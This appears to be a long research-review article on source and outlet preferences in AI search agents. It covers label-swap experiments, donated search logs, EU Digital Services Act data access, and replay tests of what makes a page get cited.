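| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.4 / 19.0 | 23.1 / 6.9 | 16.6 / 1.4 |
| DeepSeek's version of the same Llama | 21.3 / 4.1 | 8.4 / 10.8 | 16.6 / 0.0 |
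| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.7 / 10.7 | 4.0 / 5.8 | 0.4 / 0.0 |

When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4 ranked the sources almost as strictly as possible. Their revealed preferences, measured with the source names attached to an article, were weaker but still clear. The smallest Llama model had much weaker stated preferences than these two. DeepSeek's version of Llama started from the same base model as Meta's but had much weaker revealed preferences among news outlets, so later training must also affect these preferences.

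Models with strong preferences produced similar rankings of the outlets. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because the models were trained on much the same web pages. But a simple count of mentions did not explain the ranking. In ten public collections of training text, Fox News appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" more often than CNN or the BBC did, yet the models ranked Fox News low and the other two high.

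A model's stated ranking of outlets sometimes predicted its choices poorly. When Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with their follower counts on X, GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked directly but tended to choose articles from those with more. Auditors therefore cannot learn which outlets an agent will favour just by asking it.

### The subject and the form of the name

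A source's advantage can depend on the subject. The models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of electronics comparisons and 51% of grocery comparisons. These differences are sensible, since a medical journal has no special authority on computer vision. But for papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation, which is harder to defend. The subject mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

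The form of the name can matter too. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the X handle @apfactcheck and 51% when given the X account's URL. The outlet's own URL caused no such drop. An auditor should therefore use the form that appears in the agent's search results. Khan and colleagues also warn that an impostor could choose a name or handle that a model mistakes for a trusted outlet's.

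### Real coverage of 3,855 news events

Invented articles about a rained-off concert differ little from one another. For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents articles from the left, centre and right side by side. For each event, a model received one article of each kind and chose which to publish.

The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version and showed them in another. In three more versions, they swapped names between articles, for example by giving the left-leaning outlet's name to the right-leaning article and vice versa. Most models already chose right-leaning articles less often when the names were hidden, and showing the names increased the imbalance. After the swaps, the models often chose right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models showed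 much less of this effect.

This result offers one possible explanation for the left-leaning citations that some audits of AI search products have found, but it does not show how much of that slant comes from outlets' names. The models did not search and had to pick one of three articles they were given, whereas an agent can search again or cite several pages. The prompt also asked about journalistic standards, which made an outlet's reputation more relevant than it would be to a user who only asks what happened at a summit.

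The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Phi-4, the largest whose size is public, has 14.7 billion parameters, and none of the twelve was trained on data from after January 2025.

### Which source wins when the facts conflict

When two sources contradict each other, the choice between them also determines the answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that differed in one fact about an invented person, place or organization, such as a date of birth. The sources were invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users, so the models could not know their track records.

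The researchers first measured how likely a model was to give table A's answer when neither table had a source. They then added the sources and calculated

source preference = (probability of A's answer with sources) − (probability of A's answer without sources)

If a model gave A's date a probability of 55% without sources and 70% when A came from a government registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry would be 15 percentage points.

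The models generally ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Most models rarely chose the option of saying the question couldn't be answered, although they had no way to know which table was right.

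Repetition could reverse the ranking. When the social media user's table appeared twice, the models switched to its answer, with an average shift of 30 points. The average shift was only six points when a single table named two social media users as its sources. The models were therefore responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it. News articles often appear on several sites, so an agent that retrieves three copies of one report may give it too much weight.

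Schuster and colleagues also compared stated preferences with behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one revealed by behaviour, but stronger. In 38, the two pointed in opposite directions.

### Newer models that search for themselves

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, including some based on GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents searched the web to answer 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. Real search results differ in quality, so the team compared items from different sites that met the same requirements in a request. A separate model judged whether items met the requirements without seeing the sites' names. The team also rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position.

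Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three fields. All 12 preferred Walmart, for example, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. The team then looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, a typical agent selected the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time, and when both sites were neutral, 19% of the time.

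The preferred sites' items may have had advantages that the list of requirements didn't cover, so Song and colleagues also ran a label swap. The same item carried a preferred site's label in some runs and an avoided site's label in others. The table shows how many percentage points more often an agent selected an item when it carried the preferred label.

| Model | Products | Hotels | Academic papers |
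|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 (not significant) | 13.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |

The label alone therefore affects newer models too, although this experiment did not include news.

*What Drives AI Citations?* reports a weaker effect of publishers' names. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked five products using a short description of each product and an excerpt about it from another website. Revealing the names of the excerpts' publishers changed the rankings 1.3 and 1.6 times as much as repeating the same prompt. Revealing the products' brands changed them 2.1 and 3.3 times as much. The models were choosing between products, not publishers, which may be why the publishers' names mattered less.

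### Telling the model to ignore the name

A line in the system prompt may not remove a source preference. In one version of the AllSides test, Khan and colleagues told the models to set aside preconceived notions about news sources and judge only the quality of the article. The instruction did little to reduce the imbalance and sometimes increased it.

The models did respond to some other instructions. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt told it to focus on price. Perhaps models can more easily follow an instruction about what to look for than one about what to disregard.

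Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when a shopper cared about price but the product listings did not give one. Telling five models that the site was unrelated to price barely changed their choices, but when told that the retailer they avoided was usually cheap, they chose the preferred site 7 to 23 percentage points less often. Adding the same price to both listings also reduced the preference in all five models. The models seem to have used the site's name to guess the missing price, so an agent that reads only short snippets may rely on names more than one that reads whole pages.

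A general instruction can sometimes reduce the influence of an outlet's name. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of news articles and changed only the name at the top. A prompt to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the name's influence by 89%. This test used one small model that rated articles one at a time, so the prompt may be less effective when an agent compares search results.

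Newer models do respond when they are told which outlet a user likes, as the stored memories in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* showed.

### When trusting a reputation is reasonable

Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable, but a simple calculation shows why they can be. Suppose outlet A is right about 95% of the claims that a model cannot check itself, and outlet B about 80%. They contradict each other, and exactly one is right. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is A is

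(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

A model that ignored outlet names would discard this information. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 American users of language models and found broad support for the principle that a model should change its mind more readily for a more reliable source.

Models' preferences also partly match expert opinion. The main model in Liao and Cao's study ranked eight outlets much as MBFC does, with a correlation of 0.88. Liao and Cao consider most of this preference warranted.

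If two articles are equally good, a model that uses reputation only to break ties will still choose the better-known outlet every time. A high preference percentage therefore doesn't prove that the model trusts that outlet too much. To measure how much weight an outlet's name carries, an auditor has to give the model a reason to choose the lesser-known outlet.

Tests that change the named outlet but keep the text the same provide the best evidence that a preference for certain sources can be a fault. Song and colleagues' agents usually passed over the better item when it came from a site they tended to avoid. Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article, one with named sources and public records and the other with anonymous sources and sensational wording. Their main model rated the sensational version as credible under a respected outlet's name, and the well-sourced version as not credible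 under a tabloid's. Overall, the outlet's name affected the model's ratings about 1.8 times as much as the evidence did. However, the prompt asked whether the screenshot showed "a credible, trustworthy news source", which is partly a question about the outlet.

A preference can also be wrong. The same model rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, but MBFC ranks the *Mirror* higher.

New outlets have a different problem, because a model cannot have learned the record of an outlet that started after its training ended. A model can also keep preferring a source when the reason for the preference no longer applies. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where the products were equally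 good. If agents' selections become training data for later models, established outlets could keep gaining at the expense of new ones. Schuster and colleagues add that ranking institutions at the top can drown out marginalized people who know more about a subject than the institutions do.

### Accuracy data that would settle the question

To find out whether a model's trust is justified, an auditor has to compare the model's choices with the truth, not only with ratings of outlets.

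Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a news outlet had given a certain figure, and recorded how far the model's answer moved. They varied both the outlet, which was one of 132 real ones, and the figure, which ranged from a third of the true value to three times it. The shift in the model's answer had a correlation of only 0.07 with the outlet's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Larger and newer models were no better at taking reliability into account.

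Part of the problem was that the models misjudged the outlets. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with a combined set of expert ratings. The models also did not fully use their own judgements. Even when they had just rated an outlet, how far they moved correlated at only 0.46 with that rating.

These effects are weak, while Khan and colleagues found strong preferences, perhaps because they made the models compare two outlets directly and Ashkinaze and colleagues named only one at a time. Ashkinaze and colleagues also assigned the figures to outlets at random, so a reliable outlet was no more likely to be right than an unreliable one. Their experiment therefore tests whether models give more weight to reliable outlets, but not whether doing so would make real answers more accurate.

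To find out whether a model's preference for certain outlets makes its answers more accurate, an auditor would need claims that outlets really published, checked by people who do not know where each claim came from. Where two outlets contradict each other, the auditor could have the model choose between them, once with the names shown and once with them hidden. The preference is useful if the model is right more often with the names shown, and a fault if it is right less often. If accuracy stays the same but most of the citations move to a few famous outlets, the preference takes readers from other outlets without improving the answers.

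Each outlet's accuracy record should be separate for each subject, because an outlet can be excellent on medicine and poor on finance. An auditor can also invent outlets and state their records in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) does this with fictional informants, varying both their past accuracy and the subject of the claim. If a model still chooses a famous outlet over an unknown one with a clearly better stated record on the same subject, it is giving fame too much weight. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swaps "high" and "low" trust labels while keeping the text and outlet the same, which separates the effect of the rating from that of the outlet's name.

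Collecting real records would take a lot of work, because an auditor needs more than 400 checked claims from each outlet to have an 80% chance of telling one that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. A new outlet may have far fewer. If 38 of its first 40 claims were correct, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. A model that always ranked it below an established outlet with 90% accuracy would be treating its short record as evidence of low accuracy.

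## What search logs show about the agent's choices

Label swaps test how a model chooses between sources that an auditor has given it. In everyday use, an agent first decides whether to search, what to search for and whether to search again. A search log records these choices, the pages returned and the pages the answer cited.

### When the agent writes the queries

An agent writes its own queries, so an auditor needs the user's prompt as well as the record of the search. A query that names *The Guardian* is evidence about the agent only if the user did not name the paper first. One prompt can also lead to ten queries and another to one, so an auditor who counts queries gives the first prompt ten times the weight of the second. Prompts that led to no search matter too, because they show when no outlet could have appeared through search.

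### Where the logs come from

The easiest logs to obtain come from developer interfaces. The auditor sends prompts through a program and receives each answer with a record of the search behind it. Companies differ in what they record. These logs also cover only the auditor's own prompts.

Researchers get logs of real use mainly from users. Article 15(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them, and they can donate that copy to researchers. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people this way, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. The files included each message and response, with the time and the model used.

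Search logs also come from commercial panels. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) used a panel whose members had agreed to let a company record their browsing, searches and AI conversations together. It found that people tended to start looking for information with a search engine and turn to AI assistants later. It reports only rates and ratios, omitting even the sample size to protect the panel, so outsiders cannot check its results.

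The largest study of agents' searches so far is by Amani and colleagues, from September 2026. They extended the set of donated ChatGPT conversations and added conversations from three other products, for a total of 171,264 conversations from 613 donors.

| Product | Donors | Conversations | Turns | Turns with a web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 143,730 | 690,754 | 42,273 (6.1%) |
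| Claude | 102 | 9,267 | 64,354 | 1,696 (2.6%) |
| Grok | 100 | 9,005 | 53,840 | 3,004 (5.6%) |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 9,262 | 36,020 | 1,730 (4.8%) |

The percentages average over several years in which searching became much more common. They also don't show which model is more likely to search when given the same question, because each product's donors asked different kinds of questions. For example, travel questions led to searches far more often than programming questions.

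### How often each model searched

To compare the models on equal terms, Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT donations to all four companies' developer interfaces. Half of these prompts had originally triggered a search. The team removed any prompt that contained personal information.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a search for 825 of the prompts, Grok 4.3 for 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584 and GPT-5.3-chat for 140. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT had searched for 500 of the same prompts, so GPT-5.3-chat did not search for at least 360 of those. Models other than GPT-5.3-chat had answered many of the original prompts, and some users may have forced a search from the menu.

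The companies' instructions about when to search could explain part of these gaps. The team swapped the instructions of three OpenAI models, and the table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts led each model to search.

| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
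| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Changing the instructions changed the number of prompts on which a model searched by at most 162. Under any one set of instructions, o4-mini searched on at least 338 more prompts than GPT-5.3-chat did. The model therefore mattered more than the instructions, at least among these three. The instructions came from system prompts that other people had extracted and published, and those copies may contain errors. The test also can't show why Claude searched so often, because it included only OpenAI models.

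Searching did not always make answers more accurate. For prompts on which each model had chosen to search, a judge model scored the factual accuracy of answers written with and without search, from 1 to 5. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50, but Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. The judge's scores are rough, since they came within one point of the typical human score on only two thirds of the 30 answers that people checked.

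These differences make it harder to compare the outlets each model cites. GPT-5.3-chat's citations came from at most 140 prompts and Claude's from up to 825, so the two lists of outlets partly reflect different questions. An auditor can avoid this by using only the prompts for which every model searched, of which there were about 130 in this experiment.

### What the agents searched for

The donated logs also show how much material each product gathered:

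| Product | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Results per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 |

ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time, which lets an agent adjust each query based on the previous results. However, only GPT-5.3-chat sent queries in batches through the developer interfaces. An auditor who studied Grok only through its developer interface would therefore have missed that it often batched queries for its users.

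The agents' queries were much shorter than the prompts. Nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all queries had fewer than 15. People usually type two to four words into a search engine.

Amani and colleagues also traced where the words in the queries came from. In the first round of searching, about 80% of these words could have come from the earlier conversation and 30% from the latest message (a word can appear in both). Most audits, including the team's own test with 1,000 prompts, send isolated questions, so they may miss the influence of earlier conversation. For example, a question about rents may produce different queries, and so different outlets, after a long conversation about landlords.

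Later queries became more specific by adding dates, places and names. In ChatGPT and Claude, most of the new words came from the conversation and few came from search results. Search results were a major source only in Grok. When an agent takes new words from its first results, the outlets it found first can influence the rest of the search. Tracing the source of a word is approximate, because a word such as a drug's name could come from a search result or from the model's training.

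### Which sites the search tools returned

The ten most common domains made up 21.3% of ChatGPT's search results in the donated logs and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated both products' results and also ranked high in DeepSeek's. Claude's top domains instead included the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site, was prominent only in DeepSeek's results.

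Some of these differences come from the users. If Claude's donors were mostly programmers, GitHub would rank high in any search engine's results. But the products' top domains also differed when all the models received the same 1,000 prompts. Amani and colleagues attribute this mainly to the search tools, which is plausible for a site as large as Reddit. Their experiment can't fully establish it, though, because each model wrote its own queries, and a model that adds "reddit" to its queries will get Reddit pages from almost any search engine.

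Search results were also more concentrated through the developer interface than in the app. The top ten domains supplied 47.8% of the results that GPT-5.3-chat received, more than twice their share in the donated ChatGPT logs. The 140 prompts that led GPT-5.3-chat to search may have covered fewer subjects than the logs, which would raise the figure.

### From results to citations

The citation rate is the share of retrieved pages that the answer goes on to cite.

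| Company | Donated logs | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Anthropic | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| xAI | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 34.1% | not reported |

A model that cites several pages per answer can still have a low citation rate if it retrieves many pages. ChatGPT cited four pages per answer on average and DeepSeek about five, but ChatGPT retrieved twice as many, so its rate was much lower. Rates also varied between ChatGPT's models, with GPT-4o citing 17.5% of the pages it retrieved and GPT-5.2 citing 7.8%.

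Grok's donated answers contained an average of 0.7 citations, compared with 5.7 through the developer interface. Either the app cited far fewer pages, or the files that xAI gives users leave out some of the links. Until someone compares the files with what users saw on screen, the 1.8% figure is weak evidence about Grok's choices.

An answer can also draw on pages it doesn't cite. Amani and colleagues found that 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by uncited pages, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. A judge model matched the claims to the pages and agreed with human checkers on 93% of a sample of 30.

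That range may overstate the influence of uncited pages. In the donated logs, ChatGPT retrieved about seven times as many pages as it cited, so the uncited pages had many more chances to contain a matching fact by coincidence. But even a fraction of this influence could distort an audit of outlets. If an agent takes facts from Reddit but links to newspapers that repeat them, an auditor who counts citations will credit the newspapers.

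### Finding where a skew arises

With a complete log, an auditor can compare an outlet's share at each stage. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about housing policy, none of which mentions a newspaper. It retrieves 1,000 pages and cites 100 of them, of which 30 come from one newspaper. The auditor divides the results according to whether the agent's query named that newspaper:

| Agent's query | Pages retrieved | From the newspaper | Newspaper's share |
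|---|---|---|---|
| Did not name the newspaper | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Named the newspaper | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| All queries | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

When the agent's queries didn't name the newspaper, 10% of the search results came from it. Queries that did name it raised its share of all results to 25%, and it made up 30% of the pages the agent chose to cite. The rise from 25% to 30% may be chance, because an agent that picked 100 of the 1,000 pages at random would cite the newspaper at least 30 times in about one case in seven. Most of the skew came from the queries, so hiding outlets' names in the results or switching search engines would do little to correct it.

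A query can be slanted without naming an outlet, so checking for the outlet's name will miss some slanted queries. Audits of search engines found that "voter fraud 2020" and "stopthesteal" bring up very different articles. If the auditor can use the same search tool directly, it is better to search for the user's own words and compare the outlet's share of those results with its share of the results for the agent's query.

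The auditor should also compare cited and uncited pages within the same subject. Suppose the agent cites one in five science pages and one in ten politics pages, regardless of outlet. If one outlet supplies 50 of 100 science results and 10 of 100 politics results, the agent cites 18% of that outlet's pages and 14% of everyone else's. An auditor who combined the subjects could mistake this difference for a preference for the outlet.

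Amani and colleagues published lists of the top domains in both search results and citations, which allow a rough version of this comparison. Within each product, the most cited sites were largely the ones retrieved most. So for the biggest sites, much of the concentration was already present in the search results. The lists don't show whether the queries or the search tool caused it.

### Does the provider explain citation quality?

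One large study appears to have settled whether the search tool or the model matters more. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, sent 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to ten models in March and April 2026. The models came in pairs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. A judge model scored 761,495 citations from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

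- *Fidelity* is how well the page supports the sentence that cites it.
- *Suitability* is whether that type of source is credible enough for the subject. A personal blog scores 1 on medicine and 4 on everyday matters.
- *Alignment* is whether the page's purpose fits what the user wanted to know.

The company behind the model accounted for 88% to 96% of the variance, depending on the quality. In their introduction, Seo and colleagues attribute this to the companies' search infrastructure rather than their models' capability.

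The percentages are easy to misread, because they describe only the differences between the ten models' averages. Most of the variation in quality was between citations from the same model:

| Quality | Share of all variation associated with the model | Company's part of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 8.7% | 88.3% |
| Suitability | 4.1% | 96.1% |
| Alignment | 0.3% | 96.5% |

For suitability, the company therefore accounted for about 96% of 4%, or roughly 4% of all the variation. Chance also contributes to the 96%. If someone randomly sorted ten unrelated averages into five pairs, an average of 44% of their variance would lie between the pairs. The 96% is far above that baseline.

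A difference between companies doesn't have to come from their search tools either. Two models from one company usually also share training data and methods, and sometimes default instructions, any of which could make both models prefer government sites. The study recorded what the models cited but did not compare it with everything they had retrieved, so it can't show whether the search tools returned many government pages or the models favored those pages.

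The best evidence that the search tool affects which sources are cited comes from Perplexity. Its reasoning model had far fewer fidelity failures than its standard model (18.0% against 34.1%), but almost the same rate of unsuitable sources (31.5% against 30.0%). Better reasoning seems to have changed how the model used its pages but not which kinds of page it cited. OpenAI's results suggest instead that the model affects the choice. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini used the same search tool, yet official institutions received 41.8% of GPT-5's citations and 31.2% of GPT-5 mini's, while blogs and social media received 5.3% and 13.0%. The models must have written different queries or chosen differently among the results.

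Seo and colleagues say in an appendix that their data don't support claims about the separate effects of retrieval and generation. This is a more accurate summary than the one in their introduction.

The study provides even less evidence about bias toward particular outlets, because suitability depends on the type of source and not on who published it. A model that took all its political news from Fox News would get the same suitability score as one that took it all from *The New York Times*. The team also couldn't download the pages behind 36.8% of the citations. Downloads failed most often for forum and question-and-answer sites, so these sites are underrepresented in the scores.

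The results do show that models from different companies cite different kinds of source. Official institutions received 11.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations and 41.8% of GPT-5's. Seo and colleagues released the cited URLs, so other researchers could count the outlets.

### What the logs leave out

People who donate their data are not typical users. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) drew on the same collection of ChatGPT data for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, and they report that donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Donors also had to be willing to show researchers their conversations, and someone who asks about an illness or an extreme political movement may refuse. Amani and colleagues mainly analyzed conversations in English. Their results for Claude are based on 1,696 searches by about 100 people, so a few heavy users could change the list of top sites.

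Companies decide what to include in the files users receive. DeepSeek's files did not include the text of queries. The files also attached citations only to search results, so the researchers could not have found a citation that DeepSeek's model produced from memory. Even for ChatGPT, the averages imply that queries were available for only about 15,700 of the 42,273 turns with a search. If the missing queries differ from the others, any conclusion about how ChatGPT searches could be wrong.

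Other researchers can't recheck the donated logs either, because Amani and colleagues have promised to keep the real conversations private and delete them within three years of the study's completion. They published their code with mock data instead.

A log also doesn't show how the search tool ranked its results. If the tool returns 15 pages, an outlet ranked 16th is missing from the log, as is an outlet that blocks the crawler or never covered the subject. To tell these cases apart, an auditor can search for an article by its exact headline. If the tool finds the article this way but never returns it for ordinary questions, the cause is probably the ranking or the agent's queries. If the headline search doesn't find it either, the article may not be in the index.

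### Legal access to the companies' own logs

The companies hold the complete records, and European law is beginning to give researchers access to some of them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in this category.

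Article 40 of the DSA offers two kinds of access to data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains that they apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which reviews the request and passes it to the company. Article 40(12) covers access to data already public on the service, which doesn't require vetting.

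Article 40(4) is likely to matter more for an audit of sources, because data on which pages ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite is mostly not public. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's own risk assessment should also cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer prompts by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They suggest that the chat function could still count as a "related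 system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. An auditor who wants to know why ChatGPT answered without searching would need data from the chat function.

Article 40 does not cover most other assistants, such as Claude and DeepSeek, as search engines, because the only other designated search engines are Google Search and Bing. It already applies to Google's AI Overviews, which are part of Google Search. Bruns (2026) points out that the DSA has no separate category for very large AI services in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, notes on a September 2026 lecture by Katrin Weller, a social scientist at the German research institute GESIS.

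The first test of Article 40(4) on AI answers came in October 2025, the week the access rules took effect. The German advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch asked Google for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI Overview. The request does not cover the choice of sources.

Google's competitors may get more of its search data than researchers do. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that separate EU rules require Google to share anonymized search data with eligible rival search engines and AI chatbots that search the web. Google has appealed, according to *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (Euronews, 2026).

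Under Article 40(4), researchers could ask OpenAI how often each outlet's pages were among the candidates for a search, how often the search tool passed them to the model, and how often the answer cited them. OpenAI could provide these figures as totals by country, language and week, so it would not have to share anyone's conversations. The candidate counts would be the most valuable, because neither donated files nor developer interfaces contain them.

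## Replaying a saved search to find what moves a citation

Even a complete search log shows only which pages an agent cited, not why it chose them. In *CITECHOICE*, a GPT-5.4 agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a list of search results, but only 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Moving a page up the list had a much smaller effect than this gap suggests. When the researchers reordered pages within saved lists and had the model write its answers again, a higher place raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in one test and did not raise it in another.

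### Why logs can't show the cause

A search tool tries to put the most useful pages first, so the top page usually differs from the fifth in content as well as position. The agent's own queries strengthen this link between content and position. If the agent searches for a particular fact, pages that state it will tend to rank higher, and the agent will also have more reason to cite them.

Comparisons of formatting can mislead in the same way. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than other pages across websites. Within the same website, pages with a block had 3.4% fewer, a difference small enough to be chance. The most-cited websites used these blocks more often, on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites compared with 23% in the least-cited quarter.

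Comparing pages within a website removes the differences between websites, but two pages on one site can still differ in many ways. To find a cause, an auditor has to change one thing and keep the rest the same. That is hard on the live web because the agent's search changes every time. When the same researchers sent GPT-5.4 nano identical questions twice in a day, the average Jaccard index between the two runs was 2.7% for its queries and 15% for the pages it cited. An auditor who edited a page and asked again could not tell whether the edit or the new search had changed the citations. In a replay, the auditor instead saves the full record of a search, changes one thing in it and reruns only the answering step.

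### From a real search to an edited record

The replay in *CITECHOICE* began with real searches. In July 2026, the GPT-5.4 agent answered 129 everyday questions on ten subjects, including travel, health and personal finance. One question was whether someone who rarely travels should re-enter the United States with Mobile Passport Control, a free app, or Global Entry, a membership that costs $120 for five years. The agent sent three queries at once, and the search tool returned five pages for each. The researchers saved every message, every query and the text of every page.

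Next they looked for pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact. Before the agent searched, they had decided which facts a good answer needed. A second model, Grok 4.3, read each page's text without its title, address or rank, and had to quote the passage that supported a fact. Software then checked that the quotation appeared in the text. In the Global Entry search, two pages from US Customs and Border Protection both stated the $120 fee. The agent could correctly cite either page for the fee, so its choice affected only which page got credit.

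At least 1,894 pairs qualified. The researchers used a fixed rule to choose one pair per question. The rule didn't use the pages' ranks or the agent's citations, and the people who checked the pairs couldn't see them. If the researchers had picked pairs in which the agent's choice looked close, they would probably have found larger effects than for typical pages. They used another fixed rule to choose the *target* in each pair, the page whose text they would change. They replayed 113 pairs, and a human reviewer later confirmed that in 103 of them both pages supported the same fact. The main effects were slightly larger without the other ten.

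The researchers then made four versions of each saved record, putting the target in either the higher or the lower of the pair's two places and formatting its text either as plain paragraphs or with headings and lists. Grok wrote both texts from the saved page, with the same facts and about the same length. Software compared each version with the original record and would have stopped the test if anything else had changed.

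Finally, GPT-5.4 received each edited record with its search tool switched off and wrote the answer again, 452 times in all. In the Global Entry case, whichever text the target had, the model cited it once when it was in first place and not at all when it was in fifth, its original position. It cited the other page five to seven times in every case. Both pages had the same publisher, so the publisher's reputation could not explain the difference.

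### What a higher place was worth

The table shows how often GPT-5.4 cited the target at least once in each version.

| Target's text | Target in the higher place | Target in the lower place |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraphs | 58.4% | 48.7% |
| Headings and lists | 60.2% | 55.8% |

The higher place added about seven points on average. Some questions concerned the same fact, and the effect was 7.9 points when each of the 89 facts counted equally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 14.9 points, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 16 secondary tests they had planned. In a second test, they swapped 56 other pairs and kept the pages' original text. The average effect was exactly zero, with an interval from −5.4 to 5.4 points.

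The gap of 42.3 points in the log is between first and fifth place, while the first test moved a page by only two places on average, so these results are not directly comparable with it. *CITECHOICE* lists how many pairs occupied each combination of places, which allows a fairer comparison. If position alone had determined the citation rates in the log, the moves in the first test would have changed a page's chance of being cited by about 20 points on average, but the measured effect was less than half of that.

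Moving a search result further may have a larger effect. In the first test, swapping the results in first and fifth place changed the target's chance of being cited by 30 percentage points across ten pairs, but nine such pairs in the second test showed no average effect.

The effect of position also depends on the model. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that GPT-5.4 nano favoured the first page in a list, but in the same experiment Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited the same pages in 57% to 59% of its answers wherever they appeared. An auditor therefore can't measure the effect once and subtract it from the citation rates of every product.

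### Headings and lists

Formatting had a clearer effect on how many citations a page received. The target page averaged about 2.7 citations per answer with plain paragraphs, and half a citation more with headings and lists (95% confidence interval for the increase, 0.20 to 0.84). The answers did not contain more citations overall, and the other page in the pair lost almost none. Other pages in the record were cited less, which may account for the target's gain, but that drop could also be chance.

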